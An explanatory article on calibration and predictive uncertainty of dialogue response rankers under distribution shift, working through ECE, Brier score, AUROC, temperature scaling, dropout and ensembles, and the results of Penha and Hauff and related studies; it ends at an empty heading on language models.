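# Predictive uncertainty under distribution shift in open-domain dialogue systems

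## What uncertainty, calibration and distribution shift mean for a dialogue system

An open-domain dialogue system converses on any subject, unlike a system that does a fixed job such as booking a hotel. Predictive uncertainty is a numerical estimate of how likely a particular output of the system's model is to be wrong, and confidence is the estimated probability that the output is right. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train or adjust the model and the data it receives in use, such as a new topic, a different kind of user, or messages full of misspellings. Research in this area tests whether the confidence estimates stay accurate under such shifts.

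A chatbot with accurate confidence scores could display one next to each answer, as Rudner and Toner (2024) suggest in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. Its operators could also have it withhold a reply or ask the user a question when the score is low. Rudner and Toner add that systems with such a wide range of uses are very likely to encounter situations outside their training and testing. The scores would therefore matter most in conversations where nobody has checked their accuracy.

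### Ranking replies and generating them

Dialogue systems produce their replies in one of two ways. A generative system composes the reply word by word, as today's chatbots do. A ranking, or retrieval-based, system searches a store of messages that people once wrote and picks the one that best suits the conversation. The early experiments on uncertainty under shift used rankers, whose choices are much easier to mark right or wrong. Reply quality was another argument for rankers at the time. *On the Calibration and Uncertainty of Neural Learning to Rank Models* (Penha and Hauff, 2021) points out that generated dialogue often suffered from generic replies or replies that did not fit what came before.

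The standard test for a ranker is response ranking. Suppose Ana writes that her bread came out flat again. Ben asks how long she let the dough rise, and Ana answers that it had an hour in a cold kitchen. Ben then replies that an hour in the cold is far too short and that she should leave the dough overnight. The experimenter mixes this last message with nine from other conversations, such as "I had the flat tyre changed" and "See you on Thursday then". The model scores each of the ten candidates as a reply to the conversation so far. The experimenter marks the conversation as right if Ben's real message gets the highest score, and as wrong otherwise.

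R10@1 is the share of conversations in which a model ranks the true reply first out of ten candidates. A model that does this in 650 of 1,000 conversations has an R10@1 of 0.65, and random guessing gives 0.1. The measure has known limitations. It counts any choice except the logged reply as an error, although a conversation has many acceptable continuations. It also depends heavily on how the experimenter picks the nine wrong replies. In a conversation about dough, a reply about tyres is easier to rule out than a different piece of advice about dough. Ten candidates are also far fewer than a ranker would face in real use. Penha and Hauff note that it would choose among potentially millions of stored messages, of which only a few are relevant.

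How to read a ranker's confidence depends on whether it scores each candidate separately or divides a total among them. Penha and Hauff built their ranker on BERT, a pretrained network for reading text. It takes in one conversation and one candidate at a time and outputs a probability that the candidate is relevant. The ten probabilities need not add up to one, so all ten can be low. If a ranker instead converts its ten scores into shares that add up to one, at least one candidate always gets a tenth or more, even if all ten are bad.

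### Doubt in the conversation and doubt in the model

A model can be uncertain for two reasons, which *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2022) illustrates with a mistranslation. In 1877 the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli described *canali* on Mars. The Italian word can mean artificial canals or natural channels, and without more context both translations are valid. Uncertainty that comes from ambiguity in the input, as it does here, is called aleatoric, and training cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. If a translation system's training text only ever paired *canali* with "canals", its engineers can correct this by adding examples of the other meaning.

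If a user opens a dialogue with only "it's flat again", the uncertainty is aleatoric, because the message could refer to bread, a tyre or a glass of beer. The uncertainty is epistemic when a model trained on conversations about cooking receives a clear, three-paragraph account of a tenancy dispute.

Distribution shift should raise epistemic uncertainty. A new topic, for example, is unfamiliar to the model but not inherently ambiguous. Some shifts raise aleatoric uncertainty too. If an experimenter deletes the first half of a conversation, the remainder is unlike the training data and also harder for anyone to answer, so a rise in total uncertainty is not enough to determine which kind increased.

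There is a way to separate them numerically. Take several versions of a model that fit the training data about equally well and let each one judge the same input. Write $H$ for entropy, which is highest when a model spreads its probability evenly and zero when it puts everything on one option. Then

$$\text{epistemic} = H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average of the } H(\text{single predictions}).$$

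The first term is the total uncertainty, the second is the aleatoric part, and the difference, called mutual information, is the epistemic part. Suppose there are two candidate replies and two versions of the model. If both versions assign 50% to each candidate, the total entropy is 0.69 (in natural-log units) and each version's entropy is also 0.69, so the epistemic part is zero. If one version assigns 90% to the first candidate and the other assigns it 10%, the average is still 50–50 and the total is still 0.69, but each version's entropy is only 0.33, so the epistemic part is about 0.37. This disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine which reply is more likely.

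It is less clear how far this works in practice. Ulmer and colleagues compared eight kinds of model on English, Danish and Finnish tasks. In a qualitative analysis, they found that total uncertainty seemed to largely follow the aleatoric part, and the quality of the estimates on out-of-distribution text (text from a clearly different source) sometimes got worse as training data grew. Experimenters still have to check that the quantity that should change in theory does change.

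### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\text{prediction is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Of a hundred replies with confidence 0.8, eighty should be right. No finite test can check this at every value of $p$, so experimenters sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE (some papers read the E as "empirical"):

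$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of predictions, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, $\text{acc}(b)$ is the share of those that are right, and $\text{conf}(b)$ is their average confidence.

Ten predictions are enough to work one out by hand. A ranker, call it model A, has picked ten replies, five of them right:

| Bin | Confidence of each reply (✓ right, ✗ wrong) | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
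|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | 0.2 ✗, 0.3 ✗, 0.3 ✓, 0.3 ✗, 0.4 ✓ | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| above 0.5 | 0.7 ✗, 0.8 ✓, 0.8 ✗, 0.9 ✓, 0.9 ✓ | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Each bin holds half of the predictions, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.16. On average, confidence differs from accuracy by 16 percentage points. Model A's confidence is somewhat too low in the lower bin and much too high in the upper bin.

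The ECE of the same predictions depends on how they are binned. If all ten go into one bin, the average confidence is 0.56 and the accuracy is 0.50, so the ECE is 0.06, because the two gaps between confidence and accuracy have opposite signs and partly cancel. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) names this dependence on binning as a major limitation of ECE, and also notes its sensitivity to small test sets. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore deserve little weight, particularly when the test set is small or the number of bins differs.

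The Brier score needs no bins. It is the squared distance between the probabilities and what turned out to be true. For a prediction over $K$ options,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - o_k)^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of option $k$ and $o_k$ is 1 for the true option and 0 for the others. The experimenter then averages over all predictions. Not everyone divides by $K$. The paper that did most to popularise these comparisons, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, prints the formula with the division, yet reports scores as high as 0.75 on a ten-class problem, where the divided version cannot exceed 0.2. Brier scores from different papers are comparable only after checking this.

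For the simpler question of whether the chosen reply is right, the score is the squared difference between the confidence and 1 if the reply is right, or 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better: a wrong reply at 0.8 confidence scores 0.64, and a right reply at 0.9 scores 0.01. Model A's ten predictions average 0.226.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Suppose model B picks the same ten replies and gives each a confidence of 0.5. Five of the ten are right, so average confidence equals accuracy and the ECE is exactly zero. But the confidence scores don't show which replies to trust. Ovadia and colleagues note more generally that a model which always returns the base rate, the overall frequency of each outcome, is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

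Binning can hide confident errors. Suppose a bin contains five replies, four correct ones with confidence 0.75 and a wrong one with confidence 1.0. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.8, so the gap is zero even though the only wrong reply has the highest confidence.

Separating right replies from wrong ones by confidence therefore needs its own measure. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right reply has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that confidence separates the two groups completely, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The five replies just described score 0. Model A's replies form 25 pairs of one right and one wrong reply. The right reply has higher confidence in 18 pairs and ties in three, which gives 19.5 out of 25, or 0.78.

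A rejection curve shows the same ability in a way that is closer to practical use. The experimenter discards replies, starting with the least confident, and plots the accuracy of the rest. Model A's accuracy starts at 50%, rises to 60% without its five least confident replies, and reaches 100% when only the two replies with confidence 0.9 remain. Model B's accuracy stays at 50% on average however many replies the experimenter discards.

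| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ECE (two bins) | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | 0.226 | 0.250 |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy after rejecting half | 0.60 | 0.50 on average |

Model B has the better ECE, but model A has the better Brier score, because the Brier score combines a calibration term with a term for how far individual predictions move away from the base rate. This makes it a fairer single measure, but a worse score does not show which of the two has deteriorated.

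Papers differ in how they use AUROC and rejection curves, which can mislead readers. Ulmer and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well uncertainty separates familiar inputs from out-of-distribution ones. A model can do well at this and still fail to separate its right answers from its wrong ones on familiar inputs. Ovadia and colleagues plot a curve similar to the rejection curve, but with a confidence threshold on the horizontal axis instead of the share rejected. They also plot the number of predictions that remain at each threshold, which matters because a model may perform very well on predictions above 0.9 confidence but make few of them.

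### Four ways to obtain the number

**Softmax confidence** comes free with nearly every classifier. The network produces a raw score $z_k$ for each option, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The largest $p_k$ is the confidence. Rudner and Toner give two reasons to distrust it. Training rewards accurate outputs more than calibrated probabilities, so an answer given 99.9% may be no more likely to be correct than one given 95%. The function also cannot express "none of the above", because its probabilities must sum to 100% across the available options. Guo and colleagues explain how overconfidence arises. After a large network has learned to classify nearly all its training examples correctly, training continues to lower the loss by pushing the probabilities of those answers closer to one.

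**Temperature scaling** repairs this after training with a single number $T$. One divides every raw score by $T$ before applying the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a ranker divides a single total among ten candidates. It gives raw scores of 4 to Ben's advice about the dough, 2 to the candidate about the tyre and 1 to the Thursday message. The other seven score so low that their shares are negligible.

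| Candidate | Raw score | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ (unchanged) | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the dough overnight | 4 | 98.0% | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| Tyre | 2 | 1.8% | 11.4% | 23.1% |
| Thursday | 1 | 0.2% | 4.2% | 14.0% |

If replies with a confidence around 84% are right only 63% of the time, a temperature near 2 is about right for correcting the model. In practice, one chooses the $T$ that gives the true answers in a held-out labelled set the highest probability, as measured by the lowest average negative log-likelihood. Guo and colleagues report that the search takes about ten steps and a fraction of a second. On one of their image classifiers, a 110-layer network for a hundred classes, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. It helped less on text, where ECE fell from 8.02% to 4.11% on newsgroup posts and did not improve on a set of Reuters articles for which the model was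 already well calibrated.

The order of the candidates stays the same at every temperature, so R10@1 does not move. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other method of the same linear family has this property, and that a higher temperature always means higher entropy for a classifier. They also describe a trap. If the model happens to make no errors on the held-out set, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which makes every prediction fully confident. With a small held-out set that can easily be luck, and a simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1. (Chatbot users know temperature as a dial for more or less varied text. The formula is the same, but there people set it by hand and nobody fits it to labelled answers.)

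For a ranker like Penha and Hauff's, which outputs one relevance probability per pair, temperature scaling can correct the size of the probabilities but adds no information about which replies are wrong. Dividing the logits by $T$ moves all the probabilities towards or away from 0.5 without changing their order, so AUROC and the rejection curve stay the same.

**Monte Carlo dropout** tries to add some. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so that the network does not lean too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends. Penha and Hauff, following work by Gal and Ghahramani from 2016, leave it on:

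1. Train one model with dropout as usual.
2. Run the same conversation and candidate through it several times, with different units off each time.
3. Take the average of the outputs as the prediction.
4. Take their variance as the uncertainty.

Suppose five runs on one candidate give relevance probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, and five runs on another give 0.99, 0.95, 0.45, 0.98 and 0.63. Both average 0.8, but the variance is 0.008 for the first candidate and about 0.048 for the second, a difference that a single softmax probability would not show.

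**Deep ensembles** get the variation from separate models. One trains several copies of a model on the same data from different random starting points, runs each input through all of them, and again uses the average as the prediction and the variance as the uncertainty. The copies' predictions tend to agree on inputs that resemble the training data, because that data constrained them there, and may differ elsewhere. Rudner and Toner caution that nothing guarantees this. All the copies can make the same mistake on an unfamiliar input, and their agreement then gives a false impression of safety.

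The methods differ a good deal in price. Ovadia and colleagues list the storage and computation, which for $k$ repetitions come to this:

| Method | Models to train | Models to store | Runs per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | 1, plus one run over the held-out set | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | $k$ |
| Deep ensemble | $k$ | $k$ | $k$ |

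A ranker that reads one candidate at a time needs one run per candidate for each run listed in the last column, so ten candidates and ten repetitions take a hundred passes through the network for a single reply. Fewer repetitions may be enough. In the image experiments of Ovadia and colleagues, most of the benefit of ensembles came from the first five members, and dropout gained little from more than about five runs.

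### Why a fit on one distribution carries no guarantee on another

Before describing their methods, Guo and colleagues mention in passing that they assume the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. All their results depend on this assumption.

Calibration depends on the population of inputs, because the 80% in "right 80% of the time at confidence 0.8" is an average over that population. Suppose a model talks about cooking half the time and law the other half, and always reports a confidence of 0.7. It is right 90% of the time on cooking and 50% on law, so it is right 70% of the time overall and its ECE is zero. If the operator moves it, unchanged, to a legal advice forum, its confidence stays at 0.7 but its accuracy falls to 50%, so its ECE rises to 0.20. The model is no worse at either subject, but it is now miscalibrated because 0.7 was its average accuracy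 over both subjects and the forum covers only law.

The model usually gets worse as well, because the new conversations cover subjects it was not trained on. Temperature scaling does not fix this. Mattei and Loureiro show that the fitted temperature is the value at which the model's predicted loss equals its actual loss on the held-out set, but this equality need not hold on other data. If accuracy falls by thirty points on new conversations while the raw scores keep their usual spread, confidence stays the same and the full thirty-point drop becomes calibration error. Refitting $T$ would require labelled conversations from the new setting, which an operator who did not foresee the shift does not have.

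Distribution shift also undermines methods with firmer mathematics. Conformal prediction produces a range or set of answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate, but the guarantee holds only if new data come from the same process as the calibration data. Rudner and Toner remark that the applications where people most want reliable uncertainty are the ones that violate this assumption, and that the violation is often impossible to detect. Dropout and ensembles have no such guarantee. There is reason to expect their uncertainty to rise on unfamiliar inputs, but whether it rises enough has to be tested by experiment.

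### The image tests that came first

The design of those experiments comes from computer vision. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) took the validation images of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and corrupted them in 15 ways, including noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. They applied each corruption at five levels of severity, which produced 75 corrupted versions of the set. Networks were to be trained on clean images, with the corrupted ones used only for testing.

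Two features of this design mattered later. The damage does not change an image's correct label (a toucan in fog is still a toucan), so accuracy can be measured however strong the damage is. The five levels also let an experimenter plot a curve across degrees of shift, where earlier work had a single comparison. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only errors and did not test whether the networks' confidence fell along with their accuracy.

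Ovadia and colleagues asked that. They used 16 corruption types at five levels on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images in ten classes, and compared softmax confidence, temperature scaling, dropout, ensembles of ten models and several Bayesian methods. Accuracy and calibration got worse with severity for every method. The table gives the ECE across all corrupted versions, at the median and at the 75th percentile, where a quarter of the versions are worse still:

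| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling helped most where the shift was mild. On the harder CIFAR-10 corruptions its calibration error nearly quadrupled, while that of the ensembles tripled from a lower base. The ensembles' lead did not seem to come from size alone, since single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong shift. On advertising clicks, where the shift consisted of scrambled input features, temperature scaling made calibration worse, with a median ECE of 0.113 against 0.097 for the untouched model. Ensembles had no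 advantage there either (0.100), and dropout did best at 0.085. On a genomics task that mixed familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time even under the best method.

The language experiment was the weakest part of the study for readers interested in conversation. It used a small recurrent network to sort newsgroup posts into ten groups, and the shifted inputs were posts from ten other groups, so the correct label was never among the model's options. The experiment could test whether uncertainty rose on these inputs, but unlike the image tests, it could not measure how calibration changed as the shift increased. Uncertainty rose consistently only for ensembles.

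Roschewitz and colleagues doubted that artificial damage stands in well for real change, and trained 420 image classifiers on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as hospitals with different scanners. Ensembling remained one of the most effective methods. Classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and several recent techniques designed for shift did not clearly beat simpler ones. Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data. These results are about images and apply to dialogue only by analogy, but the one about pretrained models is relevant because dialogue rankers also build on pretrained networks.

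Dialogue researchers adopted the general approach but had to find their own kinds of shift. Following Ovadia and colleagues, Penha and Hauff trained a response ranker on one collection of conversations and tested it on another. Separately, they changed how they selected the incorrect candidate responses. In *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty under Distributional Shift on Dialogue Dataset*, Lee, Park and Choi (2021) argued that a change of domain covers only some of the problems that arise in real conversations. They measured accuracy and calibration as they increasingly corrupted the dialogue, a method closer to Hendrycks and Dietterich's work on photographs.

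## Ranking replies in an unfamiliar domain, and noticing when none fits (2020 and 2021)

Penha and Hauff used three collections of online help conversations. MSDialog contains 35,500 conversations from a question-and-answer forum for Microsoft products, which yield 246,000 pairs, each made up of a conversation so far and its next message. MANtIS has 1.3 million such pairs from 14 Stack Exchange sites, including one about the Ubuntu operating system and one about travel. The third collection has 184,000 pairs from a live chat channel for Ubuntu users, where several conversations often ran at once, so the compilers had to separate them.

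They fine-tuned a separate BERT ranker on each collection, with one pass through the data. Half of the training pairs joined a conversation to its real next message, and half joined it to a wrong one. In their cross-domain test, they run the ranker on a different collection from the one it was trained on. In their cross-negative-sampling test, they keep the same collection and change only how they choose the wrong messages.

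### Three ways to choose the wrong candidates

The simplest procedure draws messages at random from the whole collection. For Ana's flat bread, this gives candidates like the one about the tyre.

The second procedure is a keyword search. It uses the conversation as the query and takes the messages ranked highest by BM25, a standard formula that scores messages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It might return "My bread was flat until I replaced the oven", which uses some of Ana's words but does not answer her.

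The third procedure compares meanings. A network called Sentence-BERT turns the conversation and every message into lists of numbers, and the procedure picks the messages whose lists are most similar to the conversation's. It can find "Let it prove longer, somewhere warm" even if hardly any words match. That message might well have helped Ana, but the test would count it as a wrong reply, so this procedure makes the known weakness of R10@1 worse.

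All three rankers trained with wrong candidates from the keyword search. Random candidates and candidates chosen by meaning were therefore the unfamiliar ones.

### Accuracy and calibration after the change

Each cell gives R10@1 first and ECE second:

| Tested on | MANtIS ranker | MSDialog ranker | Ubuntu ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANtIS | 0.615 / 0.003 | 0.398 / 0.009 | 0.349 / 0.016 |
| MSDialog | 0.653 / 0.010 | 0.652 / 0.006 | 0.306 / 0.023 |
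| Ubuntu | 0.422 / 0.028 | 0.495 / 0.014 | 0.834 / 0.002 |
| Own collection, random wrong replies | 0.263 / 0.011 | 0.298 / 0.029 | 0.318 / 0.050 |
| Own collection, wrong replies chosen by meaning | 0.310 / 0.009 | 0.239 / 0.027 | 0.182 / 0.045 |

On familiar data, the rankers put the true reply first in 70% of conversations on average. That share fell to 44% on a different collection and to 27% with unfamiliar wrong candidates. Penha and Hauff report that ECE was on average 4.6 times higher on a different collection and 7.9 times higher with the unfamiliar candidates.

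Both the preprint and the conference version give the average ECE on familiar data as 0.036 in the text. The decimal point must be misplaced, because the three cells in the table average about 0.0037, and the two multiples make sense only with the smaller figure.

The multiples also start from a very low base. The average cross-domain ECE is still only 0.017, and the highest in the table is 0.050, a gap of five percentage points. A low ECE is easy to reach here, since a ranker that gave every pair a probability of 0.5 could score zero, like model B in the earlier example. The loss of accuracy was far more serious than the loss of calibration, at least as this test measured it.

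The effect of changing domains depends on the direction of the change. The MANtIS ranker did as well on MSDialog as the ranker trained there (0.653 against 0.652), although its ECE was somewhat higher. The MSDialog ranker reached only 0.398 on MANtIS. MANtIS is about five times larger and covers more subjects, and either or both of these advantages could explain the difference. A shared subject did not ensure good transfer. MANtIS includes a site about Ubuntu, yet its ranker did worse on the Ubuntu chat than the MSDialog ranker, which was trained on Microsoft questions, and had twice the calibration error. Chat users type short lines while forum users write longer posts, so the form of the messages may matter as much as their topic.

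The results with random candidates are the strangest. Unrelated replies should be easier to rule out than replies on the same topic, but the MANtIS ranker's accuracy fell from 0.615 to 0.263 when random wrong candidates replaced those found by keyword search. One possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that the rankers had learned a shortcut. In training, a message that repeated many of the conversation's words was often a wrong candidate, picked by the search because of that overlap. A ranker that learned to score such messages lower would have no basis for doing the same to a random message, which usually shares few words with the conversation.

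The conversations in these collections vary in topic, but they are all about getting help, usually with a computer. Moving from Microsoft's forum to the Ubuntu channel is a real change of domain, but a much smaller one than moving to small talk, family news or an argument about a film. Replies in these casual conversations also depend less on the previous message, so the single logged reply is an even poorer standard of correctness there. The experiment is good evidence that a modest shift can disturb calibration, but it does not estimate the error in open-domain chat.

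### When wrong replies outnumber the right one

All the ECE figures above come from tests with equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant replies, the same mix as in training. The R10@1 figures in the same cells come from lists with one true reply and nine wrong ones, which is much closer to actual use.

Penha and Hauff also plotted calibration with one to eight wrong replies for each true one, without changing the domain. With one wrong reply, the share of relevant replies matched the predicted probability almost exactly on all three collections. The match worsened as the number of wrong replies increased.

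A little arithmetic gives the direction and likely size of the error. Take 1,000 pairs to which a calibrated ranker gives a probability of 0.8, so that 800 are relevant and 200 are not. If there are eight times as many wrong replies of the same kind, the ranker gives 0.8 to 800 relevant pairs and 1,600 irrelevant ones. Only a third are now relevant. In general, for a ranker calibrated on equal numbers and then used with $m$ wrong replies per right one,

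$$p_{\text{true}} = \frac{p}{p + m(1-p)}.$$

With $m = 8$, a stated probability of 0.5 should be corrected to 0.11, and 0.95 to 0.70. An operator who knows $m$ can make this correction with the formula. This is harder in a real search through a whole store of messages, because $m$ is enormous and varies between conversations, and a keyword search may already have removed the easy wrong replies.

### What ensembles and dropout repaired

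Penha and Hauff repeated the calibration tests with deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Over all fifteen settings, ensembles lowered ECE by 14% on average and dropout by 10%. The six transfers between collections look less favourable:

| Trained on → tested on | Change in ECE, ensemble | Change in ECE, dropout |
|---|---|---|
| MANtIS → MSDialog | −3% | −27% |
| MANtIS → Ubuntu | −5% | −1% |
| MSDialog → MANtIS | +25% | +8% |
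| MSDialog → Ubuntu | +23% | +6% |
| Ubuntu → MANtIS | −55% | −10% |
| Ubuntu → MSDialog | −26% | −9% |

Both methods made calibration worse whenever the ranker was trained on MSDialog. Averaged over the six transfers, ensembles reduced ECE by about 7% and dropout by about 5%, which is very little compared with a rise of 4.6 times. Ensembles also raised ECE by 25% for the Ubuntu ranker on its own collection, but that hardly matters because the base was only 0.002.

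When the wrong candidate replies changed, both methods lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in every case. Ensembles cut it by 19% on average, and dropout cut it by 8%. The MANtIS ranker, which started with the smallest errors, improved the most (by 31% and 38% with ensembles). The Ubuntu ranker started with the largest errors, and neither method reduced them by more than 8%.

Few of these changes are statistically significant. Each method brought a significant reduction in only three of the twelve settings with a shift, and none of the increases was significant. The paper does not give the number of models in the ensemble or of dropout passes, so readers cannot weigh the benefit against the extra computation. Ensembles had done much better in Ovadia and colleagues' tests on corrupted photographs.

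### Ranking with a penalty for uncertainty

Uncertainty estimates can be useful even when the probabilities are slightly off, for example in choosing the reply itself. Risk-aware ranking borrows an idea from finance, where a cautious investor may accept a lower expected return in exchange for less variation. Each candidate $r$ has a set of predictions $R_r$, one from each ensemble member or dropout pass. Penha and Hauff rank the candidates by

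$$\text{score}(r) = E[R_r] - b\,\text{var}[R_r] - 2b\sum_{i}\text{cov}[R_r, R_{r_i}],$$

where the sum runs over the other candidates. The first term is the average prediction, the second penalises disagreement about this candidate, and the third penalises a candidate whose predictions rise and fall together with those of others. The number $b$ sets the strength of the penalties. At $b = 0$ the formula ranks by the average alone.

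Suppose three ensemble members judge two replies to Ana:

| Candidate | Three predictions | Average | Variance | Score at $b = 0.25$ | Score at $b = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy fresher yeast | 0.98, 0.96, 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.045 | 0.809 | 0.775 |
| Leave the dough overnight | 0.79, 0.81, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.0001 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

The yeast reply has the higher average, but one ensemble member gives it a low score. It stays in first place when the penalty $b$ is small, and the dough reply overtakes it when $b$ exceeds roughly 0.44. With only two candidates, the covariance term is the same for both, so it cannot change their order, although it can in a list of ten. Here the term is also too small to affect the third decimal place.

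The experimenters used validation data to pick $b$ separately for each setting. In 8 of the 30 combinations of setting and method, the best value was zero. Compared with ranking by the average prediction, test accuracy rose by an average of 2% with ensembles and 1.7% with dropout. More than half of each gain comes from one setting, the Ubuntu ranker with wrong candidates chosen by meaning, where R10@1 rose by 16% with ensembles and 17% with dropout. The ordinary ranker scored only 0.182 there, so the improved one still failed on about four conversations in five.

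Across domains, the penalty produced only one significant gain, of 5%, when the ensemble trained on MSDialog was tested on the Ubuntu chat. Accuracy in that transfer rose until $b$ reached 0.25 and then fell. Ensembles had raised ECE by more than 20% in this transfer and one other, so the members' disagreement helped rank the candidates here even though averaging their predictions had worsened calibration.

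### The "none of the above" task

In every test so far, one candidate counts as correct, but a deployed ranker's store may contain no suitable reply. *None of the Above* (Feng, Mehri and colleagues, 2020) made recognizing such cases a separate task, a year before Penha and Hauff's paper.

They used an older collection of Ubuntu conversations, with about 500,000 for training and 18,921 for testing, each with a true reply and nine randomly chosen wrong ones. Their ranker encoded the conversation and the candidate reply with two separate small recurrent networks and used the product of the two encodings as its score. In half of the test lists, they replaced the true reply with a placeholder meaning "none of the above". In the other half, they replaced a wrong reply instead. The system had to distinguish the lists that still contained the true reply from those that didn't.

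They compared three methods. The first treats the placeholder as an ordinary candidate and checks whether it scores highest. The second removes the placeholder and rejects the list if the best of the nine remaining scores is below a cut-off. The third feeds all the scores in a list to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that uses their sum, with fitted weights, to estimate the probability that the true reply is present.

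Their measure was F1, which combines two things for a class: the share of flagged lists that really belong to it, and the share of its lists that the system flags. They averaged the F1 of the two classes, so that guessing gives about 50 out of 100. These are the results for their best ranker at ordinary reply selection, which had trained on complete lists of ten:

| Set-up | Without regression | With regression on the scores |
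|---|---|---|
| Placeholder among the candidates, raw scores | 60.1 | 87.8 |
| Placeholder among the candidates, softmax shares | 60.1 | 74.3 |
| Nine candidates, raw scores with a cut-off | 64.2 | 80.5 |
| Nine candidates, softmax shares with a cut-off | 60.1 | 78.3 |

Raw scores worked better than softmax shares in both set-ups, as expected, because the shares must add up to one even when every candidate is bad. Including placeholders in the training data helped little. Direct prediction improved only from 60.1 to 61.7, and the ranker became slightly worse at finding true replies.

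Feng and colleagues conclude that a system should look at the candidates as a set instead of judging the best one alone. This is plausible, but their highest figures should be treated with caution. Another version of their ranker, trained on single pairs, found the true reply in only 36% of the lists that had one, yet the regression on its scores reached 94.1, the best result in the study. Without the placeholder, the figure dropped to 77.1. A regression with one fixed weight per position can learn little from randomly ordered candidates beyond the overall level of their scores. If the true reply was always in the same position, however, the regression could learn to rely on the score in that position, which would be useless in practice. The paper does not make clear how the candidates were ordered. The results around 80, without a placeholder, are safer to rely on, though the same doubt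 applies to them.

Dropout did poorly in this study. A cut-off on the variance of the raw scores reached an F1 of 51.2, about as good as guessing, and adding a regression raised that to 52.8. But the version of the ranker with dropout was weak, with a recall of 29% compared with 56% for the best version, so this was a poor test of the method.

Penha and Hauff gave dropout a better one. They removed the true reply from half of their lists and a wrong reply from the other half, which left nine candidates in each. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to detect the lists without a true reply. One version received only the nine average predictions from the dropout ranker. Two others also received the nine variances, either from the ensemble or from dropout. A selection of the results, as average F1 on a scale from 0 to 1:

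| Trained on | Tested on | Averages only | With ensemble variances | With dropout variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANtIS | MANtIS | 0.635 | 0.686 | 0.792 |
| MANtIS | MSDialog | 0.669 | 0.731 | 0.855 |
| MSDialog | Ubuntu | 0.596 | 0.566 | 0.655 |
| Ubuntu | MANtIS | 0.527 | 0.665 | 0.738 |
| Ubuntu | Ubuntu | 0.787 | 0.829 | 0.807 |
| Ubuntu | Ubuntu, random wrong replies | 0.565 | 0.800 | 0.942 |
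| Ubuntu | Ubuntu, wrong replies chosen by meaning | 0.506 | 0.755 | 0.821 |

The paper reports that dropout variances raised F1 by 33% on average, with gains of 24% across domains and 46% when the wrong candidates were changed. The published table cells give about 40% for the latter and 32% overall. By either figure, this is the study's strongest result for uncertainty estimates, which helped most where the averages alone were nearly useless.

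Dropout beat ensembles on this task in every setting with a shift, although ensembles had the better average ECE. How well an uncertainty estimate works for one purpose is a poor guide to how well it works for another. For example, when the ranker trained on MSDialog was applied to the Ubuntu chat, using an ensemble improved the choice of reply but worsened calibration and made it harder to detect when no reply fit.

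An operator may not get these gains in practice. Penha and Hauff evaluated the forest by five-fold cross-validation, fitting it on four fifths of the lists and testing it on the rest. The domain was new to the ranker, but the forest had labelled examples from it. Someone moving a system to a new domain would lack such examples, or could use them to retrain the ranker itself.

The other reason is that the figure for random wrong replies was 0.942, even though the ranker put the true reply first in only 32% of such lists. The variances may contain information about relevance that the averages lack, or the forest may have learned some regularity in how the experimenters built the lists. Fitting a forest on one domain and testing it on another would help to decide between these explanations, but the study did not include such a test.

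### The same question for language models

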